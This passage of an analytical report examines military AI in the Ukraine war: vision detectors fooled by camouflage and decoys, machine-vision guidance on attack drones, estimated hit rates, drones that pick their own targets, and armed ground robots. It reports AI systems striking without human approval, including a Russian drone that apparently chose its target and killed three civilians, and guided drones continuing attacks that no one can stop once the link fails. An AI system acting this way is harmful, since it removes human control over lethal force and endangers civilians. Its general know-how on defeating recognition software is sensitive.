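Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on images from the intended setting is still crucial, which supports the Ukrainian approach with Avengers, whose models are trained on military footage. But it also suggests that software trained in Ukraine could do badly elsewhere. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, said in 2024 that US officials preferred data for a possible war with China in the Pacific to footage of Ukrainian fields and forests.

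Developers can prepare a detector for new conditions by simulating them in its training images. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. It did much worse on real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. They then used image generators to add camouflage to the training pictures and trained the detector again. Its average precision rose by 20.1 points on vehicles covered in foliage and by 14.4 on those under nets. With multi-spectral camouflage, which hides a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, the gain was only 4.4 points, even after they adapted the generator using 14 real examples.

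The vehicles in these photographs were close and mostly easy to see, so the test mainly measured the ability to tell one type from another. It did not measure the ability to find a camouflaged vehicle from high above. The method also works only for changes that someone has anticipated.

### Camouflage, decoys and civilians

An enemy will look for changes in appearance that developers have not anticipated. In June 2026, photographs appeared of Russian supply trucks painted with black and white stripes, which make them easier for people to see. Experts quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* believe the paint is meant to confuse recognition software, which has probably never processed a striped truck. The photographs do not show whether the paint works. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer, expects any one pattern to be useful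 only briefly. He explained in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that developers can retrain the software on thousands of pictures of the new paint, and the Russians can then change the pattern again.

Retraining the software to catch disguised trucks may also make it flag more civilian trucks, because it must accept a wider range of appearances as military. Developers would notice this only if they measured false alarms again after each update.

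Camouflage makes software miss real targets, and decoys make it raise false alarms. Both armies use inflatable tanks and dummy artillery, and Russia has painted the outlines of aircraft on its airfields. According to UNITED24 Media, thermal cameras do not solve the problem because many decoys contain heat sources that imitate a real vehicle. A force could fall for dozens of decoys without lowering its recall, the share of real targets it detects. CSIS credits the software with detecting decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but also lists both among the main things that confuse it. Both statements may be true of different decoys, and only tests with known decoys could show how often each applies. The Modern War Institute article recommends such tests for US units if the army adopts Delta.

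Civilians can resemble targets without any intent to deceive. The test by Liezenga and colleagues grouped civilian and military vehicles together, so its low scores do not measure whether software can tell them apart. ZIR, a Ukrainian recognition kit for strike drones, can identify civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, and CSIS lists all of these among its "target types". Soldiers also use cars and minivans, so identifying the type of vehicle does not establish whether the people inside are soldiers or civilians.

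Combat footage may make this problem worse. Most civilians have left the areas where the fighting is heaviest, so the footage probably shows many soldiers on foot and few farmers or refugees. Software trained on it would have little basis for telling soldiers from civilians in a town farther from the front.

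## Machine-vision guidance on Ukrainian attack drones

Most AI-guided attack drones in Ukraine steer towards a target that a pilot has already chosen, rather than searching for one themselves. The software allows the attack to continue if the pilot loses contact with the drone. This terminal guidance spread first on FPV (first-person-view) drones, which are small attack drones that a pilot flies using live video from the drone's camera. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates its large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range drones to 2026.

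### One attack, from launch to impact

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. A surveillance drone had spotted signs that a Russian drone team was using abandoned warehouses. A Ukrainian pilot attacked twice with ordinary drones, but Russian jammers stopped them both times. Another pilot, Lipa, then tried with a Bumblebee, an AI-equipped drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

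Lipa flew the drone by video until its camera showed the building. His navigator, Bober, checked the picture against a digital map and agreed they had the right target. Lipa locked on and flipped a switch to hand control to the drone's computer. The drone lost its radio link on the way down, but the computer kept tracking the building in the camera image and adjusting heading and speed. The drone hit an outside wall and exploded. Another drone filmed the impact. It was unclear whether the blast hurt anyone inside.

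A jammer drowns out the radio signals between pilot and drone with noise. According to CSIS, portable Russian jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. An ordinary drone loses contact with its pilot just before impact, when it most needs accurate steering, while a drone with machine-vision guidance can lock onto its target from outside that radius and fly the rest of the way without the pilot. Guidance also helps when a hill or building blocks the signal or the video reaches the pilot late. CSIS puts that delay at two to three seconds, in which a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

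Both armies also use a simpler way to avoid jamming, a drone connected to its pilot by a fibre-optic cable. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) reported that both had turned to these drones after having problems with machine vision. The cable limits where the drone can fly but leaves the pilot in control until impact.

### Following a target and searching for one

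When a pilot locks onto a target, the software marks that part of the video image and looks for it in each new frame. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed CSIS a module in which one algorithm tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the target's outline.

Software can follow an object in this way without identifying it. The New York Times attended a field test by NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian maker of guidance modules. When the test pilot turned the drone's camera towards the van he was sitting in, the screen showed an option to lock on to it.

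Searching for a target is harder than following one the pilot has chosen, because the software has to compare everything in view with the kinds of object it learned in training, decide whether any of them is a target, and choose one. A drone that follows may lose its target or drift onto something beside it, whereas a drone that searches may mistake a civilian truck for a target and steer into it accurately. With terminal guidance alone, distinguishing military targets from civilians and civilian objects still depends on what the pilot sees and knows.

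A source close to the maker of the Bumblebee drone told Janes (2026), a defence publisher, that its software identifies possible targets "which the human operator then chooses from". The source said the company had deliberately kept the drone from being fully autonomous.

### How much guidance raises the hit rate

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, published in March 2025, which puts the success rate of drone attacks at around 10 to 20 percent when a pilot steers all the way and 70 to 80 percent with machine-vision guidance. These figures are informed estimates from interviews rather than counts from launch records. Bondar writes that people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, but companies that sell the technology have an interest in high estimates.

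The figures are also imprecise. CSIS summarises the gain as three- to fourfold, but its ranges imply a gain of 3.5-fold to eightfold, or fivefold at their midpoints. The gain depends heavily on the pilot's skill. Operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. A guided drone that succeeds 75 percent of the time is only 1.5 to 2.5 times as successful as those pilots. Guidance probably helps novices most, and they can learn to use it in less than a day.

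It is also unclear which attempts the interviewees counted. A true hit rate includes every drone launched. Suppose 100 guided drones take off, 70 get close enough to lock on, and 56 of those hit. The hit rate is 56 percent, but a pilot who remembers only the attacks that reached a lock would report 80 percent.

The Fourth Law claims a smaller gain for its TFL-1 module. *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (Hubina, 2025) cites a press release in which the company said the module had made strikes two to four times as effective. Defence Matters notes that the module adds about 10 percent to the cost of a drone and that nobody has published independent test data. Resilience Media found it on sale for about $50 on the Ukrainian government's Brave1 marketplace. At that price, the module could pay for itself even if the gain were far below the company's claim. If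 it only doubled the hit rate, the cost of drones per hit would fall by 45 percent.

RBC-Ukraine, citing the French newspaper *Le Monde*, reports that in soldiers' early tests of the same module, all of the first ten launches hit their targets. Ten launches are too few to establish a rate, since a drone that hits 75 percent of the time would still hit all ten targets in about one of every 18 such tests. More recently, DroneXL (2026), summarising the New York Times investigation, put the hit rate of Schmidt's drones under autonomous guidance at over 70 percent. This is close to CSIS's range, though it covers only one family of drones.

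None of these figures comes from a trial in which the same crews flew guided and unguided drones against comparable targets. It is still fairly certain that guidance helps, because jamming defeats so many ordinary drones and a guided drone does not need a link to its operator in the last part of its flight, but how much it helps is much less certain.

A hit may also be imprecise. CSIS cautions that guided drones work within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius". They will probably strike a tank or a trench, but not necessarily the tank's weakest point, so they may disable the tank without destroying it.

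### Drones needed per hit

If each drone hits or misses independently, raising the hit rate from 15 to 75 percent cuts the number of drones needed for a 90 percent chance of at least one hit from 15 to two. The chance that *n* drones all miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the hit rate. At 15 percent, that chance is 10.3 percent for 14 drones and 8.7 percent for 15. At 75 percent, it is 6.25 percent for two drones.

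| Hit rate | Average drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (ordinary pilot) | 6.7 | 15 |
| 40% (highly skilled pilot) | 2.5 | 5 |
| 75% (with guidance) | 1.3 | 2 |

CSIS says that guided attacks often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This roughly matches the averages in the middle column.

In practice, attempts are often not independent, because one jammer can stop every drone sent against a target. Suppose jammers completely protect three out of four targets and drones hit the unprotected ones 60 percent of the time. The overall hit rate is 15 percent, as in the first row, but if 15 drones are sent at a randomly chosen target, the chance that at least one hits is only about 25 percent, and sending more would not help. At Borysivka, a third ordinary drone would probably have failed like the first two. In such cases, guidance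 has a greater advantage than the table shows. But guided drones can also fail together, since fog or camouflage that breaks one drone's lock may break the next one's.

Guided drones' imprecise point of impact narrows their advantage over skilled pilots. In a hypothetical case, a guided drone hits a tank 75 percent of the time, but only half of those hits disable it. A skilled pilot hits 40 percent of the time, but 80 percent of those hits disable the tank because the pilot aims at a weak spot. A 90 percent chance of disabling the tank would then take five attempts with guided drones and six with a pilot. Comparing hit rates alone can therefore overstate the software's advantage.

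### Moving targets and lost locks

Early systems often failed. According to the Institute for the Study of War, footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet attack drone, which had a similar lock, fixing on an armoured vehicle and then veering into a pile of debris at the last moment. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw". He said it worked on fixed-wing drones, but that quadcopters had trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away.

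NORDA's test in the summer of 2025 went better. Its drone repeatedly chased a moving car, and the driver could not shake it off by turning. But the car was slow, and the test took place in daylight, with no trees or power lines in the way and no other traffic to confuse the tracker. By then NORDA had extended its drones' lock-on range from 400 to 2,000 metres. A longer range keeps the drone further from jammers when it locks on, but the target is smaller on the screen and so harder to lock on to, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press.

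Soldiers who work with these drones also rate them lower than the headline figures suggest. A captain in the National Guard's Khartia Brigade and other technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This need not contradict CSIS, because a skilled pilot with a clear signal may well place a drone more accurately than the software, yet hit less often over a month of flying against jammers.

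The technology has nevertheless spread quickly. Bondar could identify only 10,000 AI-guided drones among the nearly 2 million that Ukraine ordered in 2024, although she told Breaking Defense that the real number might be much higher. By the end of 2025, NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules. Drones under full human control were still far more common then and caused most battlefield wounds.

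### After lock-on

At Borysivka, Lipa and Bober had a surveillance report, a live picture and a map, and they agreed on the target before Lipa started the attack. That satisfies Article 36's demand for a positive human action in each attack. However, they could no longer call off the attack once the link failed.

Whether a pilot can intervene after lock-on depends mainly on the link to the drone. In NORDA's test, the pilot let the drone dive at the car and could take back control just before impact because nobody was jamming the link. CSIS describes a similar arrangement in the VGI-9, a widely used guidance system. The pilot can make small corrections to the drone's path while the link lasts, but if the link breaks, the drone continues to the target. Pilots are therefore most likely to lose the ability to stop an attack under jamming, which is the condition engineers designed the guidance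 for.

Losing the link to the pilot used to end most attacks, because an ordinary drone usually crashes without it. With machine-vision guidance, the drone continues the attack without the pilot. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes about 14 seconds to cover 400 metres and 72 seconds to cover 2,000. The scene will usually change little in 14 seconds, but in 72 a bus could pull up beside a military truck, or soldiers could come out of a building with their hands raised.

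Many older weapons, including artillery shells, also cannot be called back once fired. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and stopping a drone that no longer receives commands is not feasible. The pilot therefore has to judge, before locking on, how the scene might change during the rest of the flight. This is fairly easy for a howitzer alone in a field and much harder for a truck on a road that civilians use. Unlike a shell, a drone can also switch targets in flight if its lock slips, as the Lancet's did, and may then strike something that no person chose.

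### Who chooses the Hornet's targets

The distinction between following and searching is less clear on the Hornet, a fixed-wing loitering munition (an attack drone that can wait or search over an area before it dives). Perennial Autonomy, the Schmidt company that produces the Bumblebee, also makes the Hornet. Forsal.pl's *Ukraina demoluje logistykę Rosjan jak nigdy. To zasługa dronów Hornet* (2026) gives its price as about €5,000, a tenth of that of comparable European drones.

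Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in the three months before September 2026, and most of the strikes used AI guidance, according to Rozouvan's *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (2026). Both claims come from one unnamed defence source and establish wide use at most, since neither shows how many Hornets hit anything. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, cites 130 mid-range strikes on Russian logistics vehicles that analysts identified in May 2026. The two figures can't be combined into a hit rate because they cover different months and areas, and analysts can count only the strikes they find evidence for.

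Public accounts disagree about who picks the targets. Forsal.pl cites the German journalist Julian Röpcke, who relied on video from Ukraine's Azov Corps. He says the software marks possible targets in green and the operator's choice in red, and the drone then flies at the chosen target by itself. An Azov officer told The War Zone, in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, that the AI can recognise and attack a target with no operator involved, and that this lets a crew launch several drones at once. But he said his unit's policy is that the operator alone decides, because it does not want to rely too much on AI. In the same answer, he said that a person "usually" takes the final decision.

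Other descriptions give the software a larger role. Ukraine's defence ministry says that onboard systems take over navigation and targeting once a mid-range drone reaches its assigned area, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, said that Ukraine can send hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area and use AI to direct them onto targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that the drone's maker declined to comment on what part the AI plays in the decision to strike, and that the Ukrainian army did not reply to the same question.

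Russian statements do not establish whether the Hornet drone chooses its own targets. *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* (Фещук, 2026), a Russian state media report, says drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin claimed in July that the Hornet's makers had left the choice of target entirely to software, so it might hit a bus full of children. Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) reports that in October he denied that the drone has "smart AI" and said it runs preset navigation and recognition algorithms. The second statement does not withdraw the first, since preset algorithms could still choose a target, but he offered no technical evidence for his claim about civilians.

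The Hornet can probably find and attack a target alone, but at least one major unit says its operators make the choice. If they do, that unit uses the Hornet as a human-in-the-loop weapon. The safeguard would be the unit's own rule rather than a technical limit, so a commander short of operators could drop it without changing the drone.

### Drones that choose for themselves

The best-documented attack by a drone that chose its own final target is Russian. On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence that Ukrainian officials and forensic experts gave The New York Times. Molniya drones that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and the group of about six that included the fatal drone sent no radio signals. Investigators found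 small Nvidia computers inside, with unencrypted code that listed the kinds of object to attack. They believe that an operator sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software then picked a specific object there, such as a propane tank.

This meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, although a person chose the general location. Most of the evidence comes from one side in the war. The Times' reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The immediate cause of the deaths was a crash, not the software's choice of target. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It had no radio link, so nobody could have steered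 it away.

Russia had been testing the idea for longer. In May 2025, a Ukrainian specialist cited by the Institute for the Study of War reported a Russian drone that flies in groups of up to six, selects targets and needs no approval to strike. According to Tom's Hardware, the V2U, a self-targeting drone that Ukrainian intelligence took apart, was first used in combat in February 2025.

Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, told the Times that Ukraine, too, had recently tried a fully autonomous system, against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. He also said that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. His account is more credible because he had overseen the drone programme, but he published no records of the attacks.

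His second statement fits an earlier account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Kokhanovskyy described a test near Chasiv Yar in which ten drones cut their links, entered a "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever targets they found. The drones sent back no video. *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead soldiers, and that the testers inferred that the test drones had killed them. That inference is weak because artillery and other drones kill soldiers on that front every day. It also does not show whether the soldiers were already wounded or trying to surrender, which would have made them unlawful targets.

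Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. Company representatives described the rule as a ban on AI in the final stage of an interception. Taken literally, this would forbid ordinary terminal guidance, so it presumably refers to the choice of target. DroneXL (2026) reports that Ukraine leaves this choice to people on long-range missions because the drones spend hours over civilian areas. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026), one expert said that an error on a 200-kilometre flight could make a self-targeting drone a threat to civilians or friendly troops.

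A Russian military channel claimed that Ukrainian drones now home in on people's faces and body heat, but Litnarovych, who reported the claim for UNITED24 Media, found no independent confirmation.

### Interceptors

Automation has gone furthest in air defence, where a mistaken choice is less likely because the drone hunts other drones. One participant in the Brave1 programme has built an interceptor system that automates 95 percent of the work of bringing down a Shahed attack drone. *ШI-перехоплення* (Богапов, 2026) reports that the system has passed its first combat trials over the Kharkiv region. The 95 percent figure does not measure how often the system hits its targets. The most important question for human control is whether the remaining 5 percent includes permission to attack.

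The economic case for interceptors is strong. Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026) estimates that a Ukrainian interceptor costs $1,000 to $2,000, much less than the drone it destroys. Interceptors' success rates are harder to establish. UNN's *Ukrainian interceptors are already shooting down more than half of jet-powered "Shaheds"* (2026) credits interceptors in its headline, but its figures cover all Ukrainian defences, including jamming. Together, those defences stopped about 55 percent of the more than 2,730 jet-powered Shaheds that Russia launched in September 2026, compared with over 90 percent of the slower, propeller-driven kind.

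The jet-powered models fly at up to 600 kilometres an hour, which leaves a pilot little time to line up an interception. President Zelensky said in September that a new interceptor had hit one in a test but that its control still needed work, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine has 'successfully tested' new interceptor against Russian jet-powered drones, Zelensky says*.

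## Robot assaults on Russian positions

Automation is much less advanced on the ground than in the air. Ukrainian troops have attacked Russian positions with ground robots, sometimes without infantry, but people still drive most of them by remote control. According to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), the robots' autonomy is so far mostly limited to specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions, and does not extend to driving themselves.

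### The attack near Lyptsi

In early December 2024, the Khartiia brigade of Ukraine's National Guard attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, using only machines. The force included more than 50 ground robots and aerial drones, according to the US Army analysis *Ukraine's Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment* (Boyer, 2025). Some of the robots carried heavy machine guns. Others carried anti-tank mines, and their operators meant to drive them into Russian fortifications and blow them up there.

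Planning began in July. Robots may get stuck in craters that a soldier can step around, so the planners drew exact routes on detailed aerial maps. In *Ukraine's First Robot-Only Assault*, a staff officer told the government-run outlet United24 Media that a single rainstorm can change the ground dramatically and that the maps needed updating almost daily. The team also tested how fast the robots could cross different terrain and rehearsed the attack at a training ground.

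During the attack, crews at scattered positions behind the front line drove the robots while reconnaissance drones watched the area continuously, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine military deploys dozens of ground robots, UAVs, FPV drones*. Planners had to manage radio frequencies carefully because dozens of links operating close together can interfere with one another. Larger drones relayed signals and laid mines, and small FPV drones helped the ground robots find their targets.

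Drivers need the view from above because a robot's cameras sit low and show little of the ground ahead. Jorge Rivero, a former bomb-disposal technician in the US Marines, recalls in the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* that he spent nearly 40 minutes driving a robot down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan because none of its four cameras clearly showed what its tracks were about to hit.

At Lyptsi, a robot with a machine gun fired on the Russian position, and another robot drove up to it and exploded. The blast also cleared trees that had hidden the position from the drones overhead. The brigade says it lost nothing to Russian fire, but one robot got stuck and another bogged down on the way back. Infantry then assaulted the position and held the ground.

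Most of these details come from the brigade itself. When the Institute for the Study of War first reported the attack, on 20 December, the brigade had not given the date of the attack or the exact positions it destroyed. The brigade's claim to have killed or wounded 140 to 150 Russians covers all its fighting in the area since the start of the month, not just the robot attack.

### From one dugout to an offensive

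In the summer of 2025, the 3rd Assault Brigade used robots against a dugout in the Kharkiv region that its infantry had twice failed to take. According to TAG24's *Ukraine launches over 100 attacks on warfront using ground robots*, the brigade sent four robots, each carrying about 30 kilograms of explosives. The first blew up the entrance. When the second stopped outside, the surviving Russians held up a cardboard sign offering to surrender. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*, which drew on the brigade's original account, puts the first charge at 21 to 22.5 kilograms. It adds that Ukrainian infantry then occupied the surrounding tree line within 15 minutes.

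In April 2026, President Zelensky publicised the attack as the first capture of an enemy position by uncrewed systems alone. Ivan Stupak, a Ukrainian military analyst, told The Moscow Times that the position was probably small and secondary (*Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots*, 2026).

In February 2026, robots carried out a more elaborate attack on a thick-walled school in Kupiansk. Russian soldiers were using it as an ammunition store and a base for a drone team, with nets over the windows to keep out Ukrainian drones. A New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald describes how Khartiia sent the robots through a snowstorm at night, when Russian drones would have trouble finding them. The drivers worked from a city far from the front, with relays carrying the video and commands. One robot fired rockets to drive the Russians back from the windows, and two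 more drove up to or into the building and exploded. The stored ammunition went off and the school collapsed with at least nine soldiers inside, according to the Ukrainian commander.

A robot can also defend a position. Ukrainian officers say that one with a machine gun held part of the line for 45 days in late 2025 with no soldiers beside it. But it received maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours, or about 22 times in total, according to *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026).

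In Operation Vivaldi, an offensive near Lyman in 2026, robots fought alongside infantry. The 3rd Army Corps used heavy drones to drop explosive robots ten kilometres behind Russian lines, according to RealClearDefense's *Can Robots Bring Maneuver Warfare Back?* (2026). This spared the robots a long drive across mined and closely watched ground. Other robots cleared mines ahead of the infantry. The corps claims that they cleared one difficult stretch in two nights and that two companies of sappers would have needed a week, according to Censor.NET's *3rd Army Corps was first in world to use remote-controlled demining vehicles*.

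The corps says it had retaken 277 square kilometres by the end of the operation in mid-October. It also used artillery, aerial drones and jamming, so the gain cannot be credited to the robots alone. Ryan (2026), a retired Australian general, treats the operation as evidence that robots are becoming part of ordinary combined-arms warfare, in which different kinds of forces support one another, rather than replacing it.

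The largest reported robot assault came two weeks later and apparently failed. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) traces the report to Russian channels, which published footage in early November of an attack near Lyman. A Ukrainian website, citing Russian material, dates the attack to 28 October. The channels counted 18 robots with anti-tank grenade launchers, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight with explosive charges. They said that Russian reconnaissance spotted the robots and attack drones stopped them. By 6 November, the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack, and it was unclear whether Ukrainian infantry or aerial drones had taken part. If the Russian account is right, sending more robots did not get them across open ground watched by drones.

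### What the mission counts include

Most ground-robot missions are not assaults. Ukraine's defence ministry counted more than 9,000 missions in March 2026, up from more than 2,900 in November 2025. The ministry's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026) calls them "combat and logistical" and lists ammunition delivery, other supply work and casualty evacuation as examples. A later ministry series, in Censor.NET's *112,000 missions since start of year* (2026), gives 9,072 missions for March but labels them all logistics and evacuation. If that label is correct, the figure includes no assaults. The New York Times report wrongly described all of the March missions as the work of armed robots.

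Zelensky cited more than 22,000 missions in three months, and the ministry's total for January to March is about 24,500. He said each mission had saved a life, but a soldier carrying the same load would not have died every time.

*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) is a better guide to how many robot missions involve combat. It reports that combat makes up only 2 percent of ground robots' tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a whole battalion of them. If that share held across the army, about 180 of the March missions would have involved combat.

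The rise since November also partly reflects wider adoption, as the number of units using robots grew from 67 to 167. The average unit's missions rose from about 43 a month to 54. Units can exchange points earned from verified missions for equipment, which gives them a reason to record every supply run. The monthly total had reached 31,398 by October 2026, and the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) describes the vast majority as simple logistics runs.

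Even the figures for Vivaldi mostly reflect transport. RealClearDefense reports that the robots carried out about 15,700 missions and moved 3,300 tons of cargo. If a full load was 300 kilograms, a lot for many of these machines, moving that cargo took at least 11,000 trips.

### What stops a ground robot

Russian drones destroy most of the ground robots that Ukraine loses, according to the Modern War Institute. The New York Times reported that most robots last about 24 hours before their batteries run out or the Russians find and destroy them. The head of Tencore, a robot maker, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five a day. Calculating a loss rate would also require the number of missions the brigade ran. At 20 missions a day, the rate would be 10 to 25 percent, and at 100 it would be 2 to 5 percent. The ministry's count doesn't help, because it records completed missions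 and may leave out robots destroyed on the way.

Ground robots are also slow. Supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through the area that Russian drones watch. Typical top speeds are about 15 kilometres an hour, but progress is often much slower. An evacuation near Pokrovsk in March 2026 took 12 hours to cover about 12 kilometres each way. One unit's robot spent 88.5 hours on 18 supply runs in one month, or almost five hours per run, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*.

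The driver needs a working link for most of that time. Crews switch between several kinds of link, each with its own weaknesses:

| Link | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | Simple, with no cable to drag | Jamming, hills and bad weather can interrupt it |
| Fibre-optic cable | Jammers cannot affect it | It limits the distance, and blasts or rough ground can cut it |
| Starlink satellite internet | Works far from the operator | It often carries too little data for clear video, and Russia now has jammers aimed at it |
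| Relay on an aerial drone | Carries radio past hills and buildings | It needs another drone, which the enemy can shoot down |

Some robots choose between links automatically. In Kirichenko's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline*, a soldier says his unit's robot has 16 connection points and can switch to whichever gives the best signal.

Unlike a drone with machine-vision guidance, a remotely driven ground robot that loses its link is likely to be stranded in a crater or on an open road. This makes it less useful as a weapon, but also means the attack usually stops when the operator loses control.

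### What AI contributes

Driving is the hardest part to automate. An aerial drone that briefly loses contact can fly to a set point and wait. A ground robot needs constant attention, John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said in Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't* (2026). He said the Ukrainians had experimented with autonomous navigation but had not yet made it reliable. RAND compares the task with that of a driverless taxi, which at least has road markings and traffic rules to follow. Installing enough computing power to handle a battlefield makes each robot more expensive, and keeping that computing power elsewhere makes the robot dependent on its communications link again.

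Bidochko found that most systems sold as autonomous follow a preset path or avoid simple obstacles, while operators make the important decisions. The head of Ark Robotics, another manufacturer, estimated in her publication that no more than 1 percent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Developers are now concentrating on navigation without GPS, recognising hazards, and letting a robot continue or turn back when it loses its link. Either response is sensible for a supply robot, but if a robot carrying explosives lost its link and continued towards a dugout, the operator could no longer stop the attack.

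AI also helps with aiming. In July 2026, an uncrewed boat landed a robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot opened fire with a machine gun that had an AI-assisted targeting system. Such a system could do anything from marking possible targets on a screen to keeping the gun pointed at one, so the term "AI-assisted" does not show how much the operator decided. Boyer lists AI-enabled targeting among the preparations for Lyptsi, but cites the CSIS study, which covers Ukrainian military AI in general, and the brigade's own accounts do not mention such targeting.

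A Ukrainian official quoted by Small Wars Journal opposed letting ground robots decide whom to kill, because children and elderly people still live in areas where the army fights. Leaving that decision to a human has little drawback for now, since robots that cannot drive themselves reliably need an operator anyway. The policy will be harder to maintain when one person can supervise several armed robots and each request for approval slows the attack.

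### Fewer people exposed, but not fewer people

Ground robots mainly reduce the number of soldiers under fire, not the number the army needs. Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally requires another operator, but Boyer mentions operators at Lyptsi who were responsible for several machines, though they may have driven the machines one at a time.

The 3rd Assault Brigade's attack company told the news agency AFP that it uses five or six explosive robots in a full assault, plus robots with guns. An assault with six explosive robots, two armed robots and four aerial drones would need 12 operators at one per machine, not counting commanders and mechanics. If software let each operator supervise four machines, three would be enough. Brigades also need workshops, typically with 10 to 12 people, to repair and modify the robots. Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka, whose battalion uses ground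 robots, said in 2025 that the robots had so far reduced the risk to soldiers but not the number of soldiers, according to *Näin taistelurobotit moukaroivat hyökkääjää* from the Finnish news site Verkkouutiset.

Robots probably reduce the risk to soldiers substantially, although the best-known figure for the reduction is less certain than it looks. The Modern War Institute article says the Ukrainian General Staff reports that robots have cut casualties by up to 30 percent. Bidochko gives what appears to be the same figure, but describes it as a 2024 model's estimate of how far casualties could fall in the units that robots support if the robots were used systematically. Individual cases are easier to assess. In one, Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to fetch a soldier who had been trapped near their positions for 33 days, and the seventh brought him back alive. Rescue teams on foot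 would have been exposed to the same Russian drones as the robots.

Commanders want robots to replace soldiers as well as protect them. The 3rd Army Corps aims to replace about a third of its frontline troops with uncrewed systems by the end of 2026, according to Mint's *Unmanned frontline*. But robots on wheels or tracks cannot climb through ruins or wade across a ditch as infantry can. Kirichenko notes that soldiers are still needed to clear Russian infiltrators from towns and hold the ground afterwards.

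### Surrendering to a machine

The operators already had orders to strike again when the cardboard sign appeared at the dugout in summer 2025. The soldiers showed it to the aerial drone and the waiting robot's camera, dev.ua reports. The operators read it and did not set off the charge. They then brought a small quadcopter down to the two men, who followed it to Ukrainian positions and lay on the ground.

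The law protected these men even though no enemy soldier was there to receive them. Article 41 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which binds both Russia and Ukraine, forbids attacking anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. It gives the same protection to people too badly wounded to defend themselves. The article does not prescribe a signal, so a handwritten sign can be as valid as a white flag.

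The protection also covers people whom the attacker *should* recognise, in the circumstances, as out of the fight. An army therefore cannot excuse every such killing by blaming the robot's poor camera. It is harder to judge how much an operator should have noticed through a blurred picture. Someone may also fake a surrender in order to attack, which the protocol prohibits, but a remote operator can wait to see whether the surrender is real because an attack would endanger only the machine.

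This is one advantage of a remote operator over a frightened soldier at the entrance to a dugout. Another is that the operator can understand a signal that nobody anticipated. Software programmed to attack occupied fortifications would still have identified the dugout as a target unless it could recognise that a piece of cardboard signalled surrender, which made it unlawful to attack the people inside. The ground robot's slow approach also gives those people time to signal and the operator time to respond.

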